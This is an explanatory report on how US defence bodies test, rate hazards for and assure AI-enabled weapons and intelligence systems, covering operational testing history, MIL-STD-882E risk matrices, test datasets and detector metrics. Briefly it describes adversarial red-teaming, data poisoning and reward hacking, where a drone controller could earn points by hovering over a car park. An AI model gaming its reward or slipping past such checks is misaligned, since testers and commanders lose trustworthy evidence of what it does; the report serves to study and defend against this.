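# How Defence and Intelligence Organisations Test and Assure AI Systems

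## What is tested, by whom, and why AI is hard to test

Armed forces test equipment before they rely on it in combat. This process, called test and evaluation (T&E), means running a system under planned conditions and judging from the data whether it does what its users need. Militaries developed T&E for aircraft, missiles and ships, and now also apply it to AI-enabled systems, which are larger systems, such as a drone or an analyst's workstation, that contain an AI model. The United States publishes more about this work than any other country. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports that the Department of Defense had 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

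### Four kinds of system

Some weapons have autonomous functions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more help from a person. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has chosen. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, has an experimental program for autonomous dogfighting. The program beat a human pilot handily in a digital simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. This result does not show how the program would perform in a real aircraft.

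A weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as handing a task to a machine, and AI as one way of doing it. People still disagree about where the boundaries are. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

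Perception and targeting aids find things and leave the decision to people. The best known is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. Every regional US command uses the Maven Smart System, a digital map display made by Palantir, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a March 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until the end of the fiscal year to make the system a programme of record, which brings stable funding.

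Intelligence analysts use some of the same technology. The Air Force added Maven's capabilities to its Distributed Common Ground System, the network its analysts use to examine what reconnaissance aircraft collect. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the Air Force did this after the network was in service and outside the usual acquisition process. (DAF is the Department of the Air Force.) The same detector can therefore point an analyst to an odd-looking convoy or help a commander pick a target, and the consequences of a wrong label are very different in the two cases.

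Staff also use language models for office and technical work, such as writing software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. A month later, the department announced a pilot that will use AI to help classify and handle sensitive information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Faulty code or a misclassified document can do damage even though neither task involves firing a weapon.

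### The vocabulary of testing

The programme and its contractor run developmental testing during design to find and fix faults. An agency separate from the developer runs operational testing, in which ordinary military users use the system in realistic conditions.

The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, shows why the distinction matters in practice. After an operational test in 1993, the Army made more than 50 design changes to the missile and argued that passing technical tests was enough to show the altered version was fit for combat. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), insisted on another operational test, in which soldiers had to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reports that missiles the soldiers had carried then failed to leave the launch tube because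 of a badly designed restraining pin and wiring harness. The Army redesigned the part.

Operational testers judge whether a system is effective and suitable. It is effective if typical users can accomplish the mission with it, and suitable if a force can use and sustain it in the field, given its reliability, safety, and maintenance and supply needs.

Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it suits its real use. If a contract requires a detector that finds 90 per cent of tanks in daylight images, a product could pass verification and still be no help to a brigade that fights at night. TEVV is the usual abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

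Somebody still has to reason from the data all of this produces to a decision. Assurance is the evidence and argument that give justified confidence in a system for a stated use. A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for that use. Assurance for one use does not automatically carry over to another, because proving that a detector is good enough to draw an analyst's attention does not prove that it is good enough to cue a missile.

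### Who does the testing in the United States

Six kinds of body share the work:

- The programme office buys the system, manages the contractor and writes the master plan for testing.
- The service test agencies plan and run operational tests. The Army has its Test and Evaluation Command, and the Air Force has an operational test centre that GAO abbreviates to AFOTEC.
- DOT&E approves operational test plans for the programmes it oversees, analyses the data independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.
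- The developmental testing office, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, issues guidance on developmental testing, including the 2025 guidebook.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sets AI policy and issues guidance on testing AI models. Since August 2025 it has answered to the same under secretary; before that it reported to the deputy secretary.
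- The inspectors general audit and investigate programmes. They do not run tests.

Congress created DOT&E because it did not trust the other testers' results. Before 1983 each service planned, ran and reported its own operational tests, and the testers often worked under the organisation that was developing the weapon, according to the National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998). Congress first tried to fix this in 1971, when it required the Pentagon to send it operational test results. The deputy secretary of defense also told the services to assign operational testing to commands independent of the developers.

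GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) was testimony in favour of the bill that set up the new office. It reported that the data sheets sent to Congress omitted test results, conclusions and known weaknesses. Testers also lacked aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare, so the department was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform.

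Senator William Roth gave his own explanation the same day, in a statement reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). He said that contractors and Pentagon officials whose reputations were at stake wanted to reach production as fast as possible. Roth saw benefits in that haste, as long as someone independent checked what the weapon could do. According to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, Congress created the office over vehement objections from Pentagon leaders. When a congressional committee considered repealing the law twelve years later, Pryor, one of the law's sponsors, warned in *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995) of a return to "students grading their own exams".

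The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lets the Director take views to the Secretary without any other official's approval. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, and the Director must then report whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable. The Director's power is mostly to inform, and GAO noted in 1997 that DOT&E cannot ensure that only systems with demonstrated effectiveness go into full production.

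GAO studied 13 weapons and concluded that DOT&E's oversight made realistic and thorough tests more likely, though programme and service officials often thought the extra tests wasted time and money. GAO had supported the office from the start, so its overall conclusion may deserve a little less weight than its individual findings. For example, the Air Force saw no need to test a mass parachute drop from C-17 transports before full production, but DOT&E forced the test, which showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could make parachutes collapse. The office keeps its legal duties today, but a May 2025 order cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*.

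### What changes when behaviour comes from data

The failures of the Javelin and the C-17 had physical causes that engineers could trace. Some AI is just as traceable. Expert systems and conventional search programs follow rules that people wrote, and the Department of Defense guidebook treats them as ordinary software. A machine-learning model instead gets its parameters from training, in which developers give it a large number of examples and correct its wrong outputs. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which have a meaning that a person can state, so a tester cannot read the model like code. A tester may not even know that a system contains a model. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends contract terms that require developers to disclose such "hidden AI".

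A learned model is hard to verify because there is no complete specification to check it against. Developers train a model to recognise tanks largely because nobody can write down what a tank looks like from every angle and in every light. The training examples take the place of a written description, but they have gaps. The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. A model might mislabel a kind of object it was not trained on, and a commander might then rely on that label in a targeting decision.

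Language models widen the gap because people use them for tasks that nobody trained them to do. According to the guidebook, ChatGPT's ability to write programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how reliable it is at the task at hand. In February 2025 the guidebook described generative AI testing as a discipline in its infancy. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual for operational tests of AI, excludes generative AI until methods mature.

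Aircraft testers never tried every combination of conditions either, and they rarely needed to. They flew at selected speeds and altitudes and inferred the results in between, because an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly. Testers can usually predict from theory where it will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound, and they test more closely there.

If a system's response changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in some condition, testers can limit the error between measurements. When they measure at two points a distance *d* apart, every point in between lies within *d*/2 of a measurement, so the response there differs from that measurement by at most *L* × *d*/2. Testers can make this error as small as they like by adding points. With a learned model, *L* may be huge, and usually nobody knows it. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and these failures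 can be scattered through the middle of the operating range, where no theory predicts their location. According to the guidebook, standard experimental designs tend to make these models look more predictable than they are, because the designs depend on the response being smooth between points.

A good average score is a poor guide to how a system performs in the worst case, so testers have to look for the worst case separately. Tests are also hard to repeat because nobody can recreate an outdoor scene pixel for pixel, and a failure seen in one test may not recur in the next.

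Performance also drifts as conditions diverge from the training data, for example with a new season, sensor or theatre of war. The usual remedy is retraining, which can alter any of the model's parameters and so change behaviour that testers had already checked. Fifty design changes over four years justified retesting the Javelin, and a model's developers may want to issue updates far more often. The National Academies committee concluded that the traditional sequence of developmental testing, operational testing and then fielding fails for AI, which needs a continuing loop of monitoring, retraining and retesting. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this. "We are not classically trained to do this," one speaker told the committee. The loop also needs data from the field, and units near the front often lack the bandwidth to send it back.

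Finally, an enemy will try to cause errors. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, now retired, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that rushing systems into the field is risky partly because "the adversary always gets a vote". A commander may be able to accept a detector that misses one vehicle in a thousand at random. But if the missed vehicles all share a paint pattern, an enemy who works this out will repaint the rest, and the measured failure rate will no longer apply. Testers respond with red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the system fail and use each result to guide the next attempt. Automated red-teaming tools need a simulated environment that officials have already accepted as realistic enough, which is a demanding requirement.

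### What counts as safe

Much of safety engineering aims to prevent harm, but weapons are meant to cause it, so the military needs a different definition of going wrong. Directive 3000.09 uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, such as a friendly aircraft or a civilian car. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive's list of causes of failure includes jamming and decoys as well as coding errors and human mistakes, so a weapon counts as having failed even if an enemy tricked it.

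Mission failure also counts. The Department of Defense asks for unintended engagements to be kept at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and rules out achieving this by never engaging targets. A defensive gun that never fires would not hit civilians, but it would also fail to protect its crew.

A better machine sometimes improves on every measure. When the Army compared its new AH-64D attack helicopter with the older AH-64A, in an exercise that DOT&E had insisted on, testers recorded 34 cases of fratricide, meaning attacks on their own side, for the old model and none for the new one. The new model was also about eight times as survivable and scored 300 instances of lethality against 75. With a given machine, though, improving one measure can worsen another. For example, a ship's gun may have only seconds to decide whether an incoming object is a missile. If its designers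 require near certainty before it fires, it will shoot at fewer friendly aircraft but let more missiles through, and requiring less certainty has the opposite effect.

The directive generally requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended to break off or ask the operator. Breaking off over a town may mean missing a target but sparing a family, while on the ship it may mean that the crew die. Testers can measure how many errors of each kind occur at each setting of the gun, but commanders and officials must choose the setting based on which errors they are prepared to accept.

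## Safety analysis: how hazards are found and rated

The Department of Defense has a written procedure for deciding which risks to accept, the military standard MIL-STD-882E, first published as *System Safety* (2012). The department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to follow it. Safety engineers do much of the work on paper, while the design can still change. They list the ways a system could hurt someone and rate each one, which also shows testers where to look.

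The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and risk as the severity of the mishap combined with its probability. For example, if a detector can mistake a farm lorry for an armoured vehicle, that is a hazard, and the mishap would be a missile strike that kills the people in the lorry.

### From hazard to signature

The programme manager and the contractor first write a plan for managing hazards and set up a tracking log that both can read. They then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with the system, and the conditions in which a force will use it. Accident records from similar older systems help, though a new AI function may have no predecessor.

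Next they rate how severe each mishap would be. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could put three people in hospital, partially disable someone for life, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps involve less serious injuries and smaller losses. A hazard that could kill one person gets the same severity rating as one that could kill a hundred.

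They also rate probability, from frequent to improbable. The standard prefers real data on how often something happens, but it allows verbal descriptions when there are none. "Remote", for example, means unlikely but possible in the life of an item, and "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
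|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. A potentially lethal hazard therefore rates at least Medium unless engineers remove it. Training and warning labels do not count as removal.

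Engineers then try to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks their options by effectiveness. The best option is to choose a design without the hazard. The next best is to make changes that leave the mishap rarer or milder, followed by adding devices that interrupt it, such as an interlock, and then warnings. Procedures and training rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Telling crews to double-check the screen for mislabelled lorries, for example, falls into this last group. Engineers must check that the measures they choose are in place and work.

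Finally, an official must formally accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. A separate acquisition instruction sets out which officials can do this. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equivalent rank must also agree, but civilians near the target have no such representative. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so the matrix provides a label for each risk but does not rule any out.

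The duty continues after the system is fielded. If mishap reports or user feedback reveal a new hazard, or show that a known one is worse than first thought, an official has to accept the revised risk. The programme office must also track changes to the hardware, software, users and missions. If developers retrain a model often, this could mean reopening the analysis with each update.

### Which version is in force

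MIL-STD-882E is still the current edition, with one amendment, Change 1, which took effect on 27 September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) says the amendment added a definition of civilian harm and made small edits for clarity. It added nothing on AI. In June 2026, a commercial catalogue still listed this version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current. A Department of the Air Force (2026) instruction for one of its test centres cited 882E in May 2026.

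A successor, 882F, has been in preparation for years. The Air Force wrote a draft in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking", according to Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. The draft proposed a separate criticality index for AI, which was unfinished.

A joint working group then looked for an industry standard to use instead. It identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected that one too, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical experts had listed 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. An 882F would follow only if the group recommended one and a higher council approved it.

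### Rating software by how much it controls

Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail because plenty of bearings have failed before. Software gives them no comparable record, and the standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine. It therefore has engineers rate how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. The Department of Defense uses five categories:

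1. **Autonomous.** The software controls the hardware, and nobody and nothing can reliably step in before a mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also covers displays that call for an immediate, predetermined action by the operator.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases the system has redundant, independent safeguards.
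4. **Influential.** The software supplies safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. **No safety impact.**

The category and the severity of the worst mishap together give a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
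| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigour", which is how much analysis and testing the programme must do. Index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed the rating. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth testing and analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

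These headings are broad, and Smith pointed out in a conference briefing that the table gives no detail on the specific tasks or the evidence they should produce. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives more specific guidance.

A low index number means that the software needs closer study, not that it is unsafe. If a programme skips the study, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, and so on down the scale. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

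### One model, two uses

Suppose a missile vehicle carries an AI model that draws boxes around objects in a thermal image and labels them. In the first version, the model only advises the operator, who looks at the image, checks a map of friendly positions and decides whether to fire. A wrong label could still lead to a death, so the severity is catastrophic.

The standard's definitions point to category 3 for this aid, which gives an index of 2, provided the vehicle has redundant, independent safeguards. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps, and information that could get someone killed is safety-critical. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper funded by the Navy's ordnance safety office, also treats category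 3 as the safest one possible for software that provides safety-critical information. A programme short of time could still argue for category 4, and so an index of 3, because the aid controls nothing and the matrix includes a box for category 4 with catastrophic severity.

The second version uses the same model weights, but a label of "armoured vehicle" now turns the launcher and starts the firing sequence, and the operator has a few seconds to cancel. This is category 2 if independent mechanisms have time to stop a bad shot, and category 1 otherwise. The index is 1 either way, so the chance to cancel does not reduce the required work. If the label only turned the launcher and a person still had to fire, category 3 might still apply.

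Moving from advising to cueing therefore adds one requirement, analysis of the code. This is the requirement engineers are least able to meet for a learned model.

### Where a learned model strains the method

For the most critical conventional software, reviewers read the code and then test its logic. One method, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program fires only when a switch is armed and a target is confirmed, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the switch armed, and one with only the target confirmed.

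Neither step helps much with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from learned weights. The code is mostly multiplication and addition that runs the same way for every image, so tests can exercise every branch without showing when the model will confuse a tank with a lorry. Testing every input is also impractical, since a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel can take more than 10⁶¹⁶ forms. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the index 1 tasks would probably be impossible to complete for an AI function.

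They also warn that without guidance on analysing AI, these systems will not be certified for deployment. That may be too strong, because the standard also allows the programme to record a High risk and an official to accept it, as described above. A commander who badly wants the system may find this route attractive, but the weapon would then be fielded without anyone having analysed its most dangerous function as the standard intends.

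Engineers still need a probability for the mishap as a whole, but they rarely have a good one. Suppose they want to show that the aid mislabels a lorry in fewer than one engagement in a million. After *n* independent trials without an error, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need about three million error-free trials. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

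The control categories also depend on how people use the software's advice. An operator who has seen the aid get a thousand labels right may stop checking it. The advisory version then works much like the automatic one but keeps its less severe rating. The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are a well-known example of the danger of this kind of trust. The standard partly addresses the problem by putting displays that call for an immediate response in category 2, but people can also defer to a machine when they have plenty of time.

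One remedy is to analyse the operator and the machine together. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) reports that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command supplements the standard with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses that matter to everyone involved, including noncombatants. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause each unsafe action, including poor training or doctrine.

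An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long. The targeting aid could continue an action for too long by keeping a label on the screen after the armoured vehicle has driven off and a bus has taken its place. A search for component failures could miss this because nothing has broken. When the Army office tried the method on plans for its future aircraft, it found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. Mutuel still calls the method an avenue and "not a complete solution".

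### The safety boards and their AI guidance

Each service has a board that reviews weapons for safety: the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. For weapons that several services will use, the Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) sets out a common package of evidence. The Navy's board draws members from the fleet, the naval aviation command and the Naval Safety Center, according to a 2005 briefing by the Navy's Ordnance Safety & Security Activity. A briefing at a fuze conference of the NDIA, a defence industry association, shows that the board also has specialist panels, including one for software.

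The Army also requires materiel release, in which officials certify that equipment is safe, performs as required and can be supported in the field. In a talk on the Army's Armaments Center, Werner (2025) called this process the critical path to deployment and said AI will need new test methods. Soldiers who try out equipment before materiel release need a safety release from the Army's test command. These safety releases used to specify a unit, a place and an expiry date, and the hazard assessments behind them were generally risk averse, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*. The command is now speeding up safety releases to support field experiments.

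There is little published guidance on AI for these reviewers. The most detailed known example is a set of 14 level-of-rigour tasks for AI, which the Navy's ordnance safety office sponsored and Green describes. The tasks cover requirements through to testing, and each includes questions about the function for developers to answer. The number of tasks that apply depends on how much confidence the programme needs. Nagy and Sivapragasam give sample questions, such as whether corrupted input would require extra training data and whether anyone could find enough of it.

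The Army aviation office told industry in 2024 that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI, and that it had begun to rewrite its own software safety regulation. It planned to change the criteria for control categories and how engineers determine the level of rigour. It expected to review AI whose decisions a person can override, but not AI whose decisions are final. The Department of Defense's (2023) guide to unmanned systems has a section on safe machine learning. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the CDAO's web page on AI assurance still read "coming soon" in January 2026.

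### Wrapping an untrusted model in trusted parts

Defenders of the method reply that it never required anyone to trust the model. It rates functions within a system, and engineers can change what a function is allowed to do. Nagy and Sivapragasam tried the method on an invented programme in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The scenario closely resembles a missile strike, because the robots have a "seeker" that takes over near the recipient. They found that the steps for rating a function worked as well for AI as for other software. They advised asking first whether ordinary code could do the job, and then adding a human decision or conventional hardware and software as a check on the model.

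McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a similar view in *The Safety of Autonomy*, which comes from civilian research at the University of York. They argue that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers need extra methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf call for a specialised process for the AI parts. Both papers keep the ordinary safety analysis for the rest of the system.

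An appendix to the standard shows how wrapping a model in independent safeguards can lower the risk rating. Under its example criteria, a software defect that could contribute to a death rates as High risk if there is no independent interlock, Serious if there is one interlock or human action, Medium if there are two and Low if there are three. The missile vehicle could have a map that blocks fire into protected areas, a radar that checks the target's size and speed, and an operator who must approve the shot. With all three, a labelling defect would rate as Low. If the operator approves whatever the model highlights, that safeguard is not independent, and the rating should rise to Medium.

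The reply is convincing for limits that engineers can write as rules. Ordinary code can keep a weapon from firing outside a set area, and a runtime monitor can enforce that limit during operation. The reply is weaker for the label, because nobody can write a rule for what a tank looks like. A large farm lorry on an open road would pass the map check and might pass the radar check. The programme could count three safeguards and still have only the operator to catch this mistake, so engineers need to show which safeguards would stop each hazard.

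## Testing a machine-learning system, from data to field trial

Testers can learn how often a model mislabels a lorry only by running it and counting the mistakes. Suppose the Army wants a small reconnaissance drone with a vehicle detector. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around each vehicle in the camera's view and labels it military or civilian, and a soldier on the ground decides how to respond. Testers would try the detector on stored images first, then on the drone's own computer, then in simulated and real flights, and finally with ordinary crews.

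Three Pentagon documents cover these steps. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI, and programmes under DOT&E's oversight need that office's approval to depart from them. Two guidebooks give advice on developmental testing. One, published in February 2025, covers AI-enabled systems. The other, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act in the physical world without continuous human control, so it would apply if the drone also flew itself.

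### What the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model, such as the vehicle detector, on examples that come with the right answers. It excludes generative AI, so language models need different tests. It also excludes reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature.

The exclusion of reinforcement learning matters more for a drone. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook lists vehicle navigation, defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning. A programme could therefore have official operational test procedures for the drone's detector but none for the learned controller that flies it. The guidebook's advice for developmental testers does include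 looking for "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the job. For example, a controller that earns points for keeping vehicles in view might learn to hover over a car park.

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed it without amendments in July 2026. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the department planned to rewrite its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, so the manual may be revised soon. Because the plan concerns testing policy in general, it may not change the exclusions.

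### Four sets of images

The programme needs thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, and the manual requires it to divide them into four sets:

| Set | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers and testers | Teach the model |
| Validation | Developers and testers | Check progress during training and adjust settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measure the finished model |
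| Independent test | Testers only | Measure how the model does on cases its developers never saw |

A model can partly memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. The validation score is also too high. If developers train fifty versions of the detector and keep the one that does best on the validation images, some of its lead will be due to luck. The test set avoids this problem at first, but developers can see it and may start making choices that improve the detector's score on it.

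Developers commonly reserve 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. They often rotate the rest between training and validation. For instance, they may split it into five equal parts, train on four, validate on the fifth, and repeat until they have used each part for validation.

The independent set must not share any items with the other three. It should represent real operations, include some faulty inputs, and mix familiar conditions with new ones. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data. The testers keep the independent set to themselves, and they also need access to the training data to tell which cases are new.

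Banning shared items does not stop near-duplicates from appearing in both the training set and the independent set. A drone that films a parked tank may record thirty nearly identical frames in a second. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the independent set, the model can get the second one right because it memorised the first. Testers can avoid this by keeping all frames from the same flight, and preferably from the same location, in one set.

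Testers also have to decide how much the test images should differ from the training data. A score on images that closely resemble the training data does not show what will happen in new conditions, but if the images have almost nothing in common with it, the model fails and testers learn little. The February 2025 guidebook describes measures of similarity as a research topic. It says measures of how well the data match the place where a force will use the system are generally lacking, so experts will probably have to judge the match themselves.

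Someone must also check the images for wrong labels, missing categories and data poisoning, in which an enemy plants corrupted examples. Another fault is called "giraffing". If giraffes appear far more often in the training images than in life, the model starts to find giraffes in images that contain none. A detector trained on an archive full of tanks could likewise find tanks that are not there.

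Armies rarely have many photographs of an enemy's newest vehicles, so developers may add computer-generated images. The model might then learn a quirk of the graphics, such as an unnaturally sharp edge, and fail on real vehicles that lack it. The guidebook advises testers to compare the statistical patterns in the real and artificial images and to check whether the model performs differently on the two.

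Department policy requires programmes to verify and validate the data and the model, and requires an official to accredit both for a specific use. In February 2025 there was still no official guidance on how to do this for training data, and no published standard for the models. A programme could therefore meet the requirement with a fairly thin review.

### Scoring the detector

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. It can be useless when the thing people care about is rare. The guidebook's example is a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but would never give a warning.

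Testers therefore use two other measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Precision depends on how common targets are, as well as on the detector:

precision = (recall × target share) / (recall × target share + false-alarm rate × non-target share)

Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other objects. It is used over an area where one object in 1,000 is a military vehicle. Out of 100,000 objects, 100 are military vehicles, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 objects, which is 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, or about 8 per cent, are correct.

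If testers used a set of images in which half the objects were military vehicles, the same detector would be right in about 99 per cent of its alerts. A contractor could honestly quote this figure, but it would badly mislead a commander who relied on it.

An 8 per cent success rate can be useful for screening. An analyst who would otherwise have to look at 100,000 objects can look at 1,089 and still see 90 of the 100 targets. The same alerts would be disastrous as a signal to fire. To judge a precision score, readers therefore need to know how common targets were in the test and what people will do with an alert.

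To make half of the alerts correct, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Adding a second sensor might be easier. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first sensor's, alerts raised by both would be correct about 89 per cent of the time, though the pair would find only 81 of the 100 targets. In practice, a shed with the outline of a tank may fool both sensors, so the gain would be smaller.

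Developers can also make the detector more cautious about reporting targets, which usually reduces false alarms but makes it miss more of them. Testers plot this trade-off on a curve, and someone has to choose a point on it. The guidebook warns against letting the contractor's incentives determine the choice. It gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-attack alarm whose makers are rewarded for detecting attacks, so they train it to miss as few as possible. The alarm then goes off so often that troops cannot use it.

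Combining precision and recall into one number does not solve this problem. The popular F1 score is their harmonic mean, which treats the two as equally important. The detector above, with 90 per cent recall and 8 per cent precision, scores about 0.15. A detector with 8 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision gets the same score, but it misses 92 per cent of targets. Most commanders would prefer one to the other. The guidebook tells testers to find out which score the developers trained the model to maximise, and to check it against what users want.

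### Looking for conditions that break it

Testers cannot find the detector's worst conditions by testing every possible combination of conditions. The September 2025 guidebook puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces for an autonomous system at "billions to trillions".

Combinatorial testing is one way to choose which conditions to test together. Suppose testers pick five conditions that might matter, such as weather, time of day, terrain, altitude and camouflage, and allow four values for each. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The testers make sure that every pair of values from different conditions, such as fog and low altitude, occurs together in at least one flight, rather than trying every combination. There are 160 such pairs and each flight covers ten, so they need at least 16 flights, and a standard design achieves that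 minimum. Covering every group of three values takes 64 flights.

This method works if most failures come from two or three conditions acting together. That assumption is riskier for a learned model, which may fail because of something nobody listed, such as the shape of a shadow. The method finds gaps with few tests, but it does not measure reliability, because one flight in fog at low altitude cannot show how often the detector fails there.

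Testers can apply the same idea to stored images before any flight. A training set may contain many images of snow and many of lorries, but none of lorries in snow. Testers can list the combinations that appear in the expected operating area but not in the training data, to identify the conditions in which the model will have to operate without having trained on examples.

Out-of-distribution testing uses inputs unlike the training data. For the detector, these could include a vehicle that entered service last month, a sandstorm or images from a new camera. Testers should record whether the label is right and how confident the model is. If it labels a bus as a missile launcher with 55 per cent confidence, the crew may look again, but at 99 per cent they may not. The range of unfamiliar inputs has no limit, so an out-of-distribution score of 80 per cent means little without a description of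 the inputs.

Labelling images takes time, but some tests do not need labels. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. If they mirror a picture, for example, the detector should find the same number of vehicles in it. In differential testing, they run two detectors on the same pictures and examine those where the results conflict, because at least one detector must be wrong. This method cannot reveal mistakes that both detectors make.

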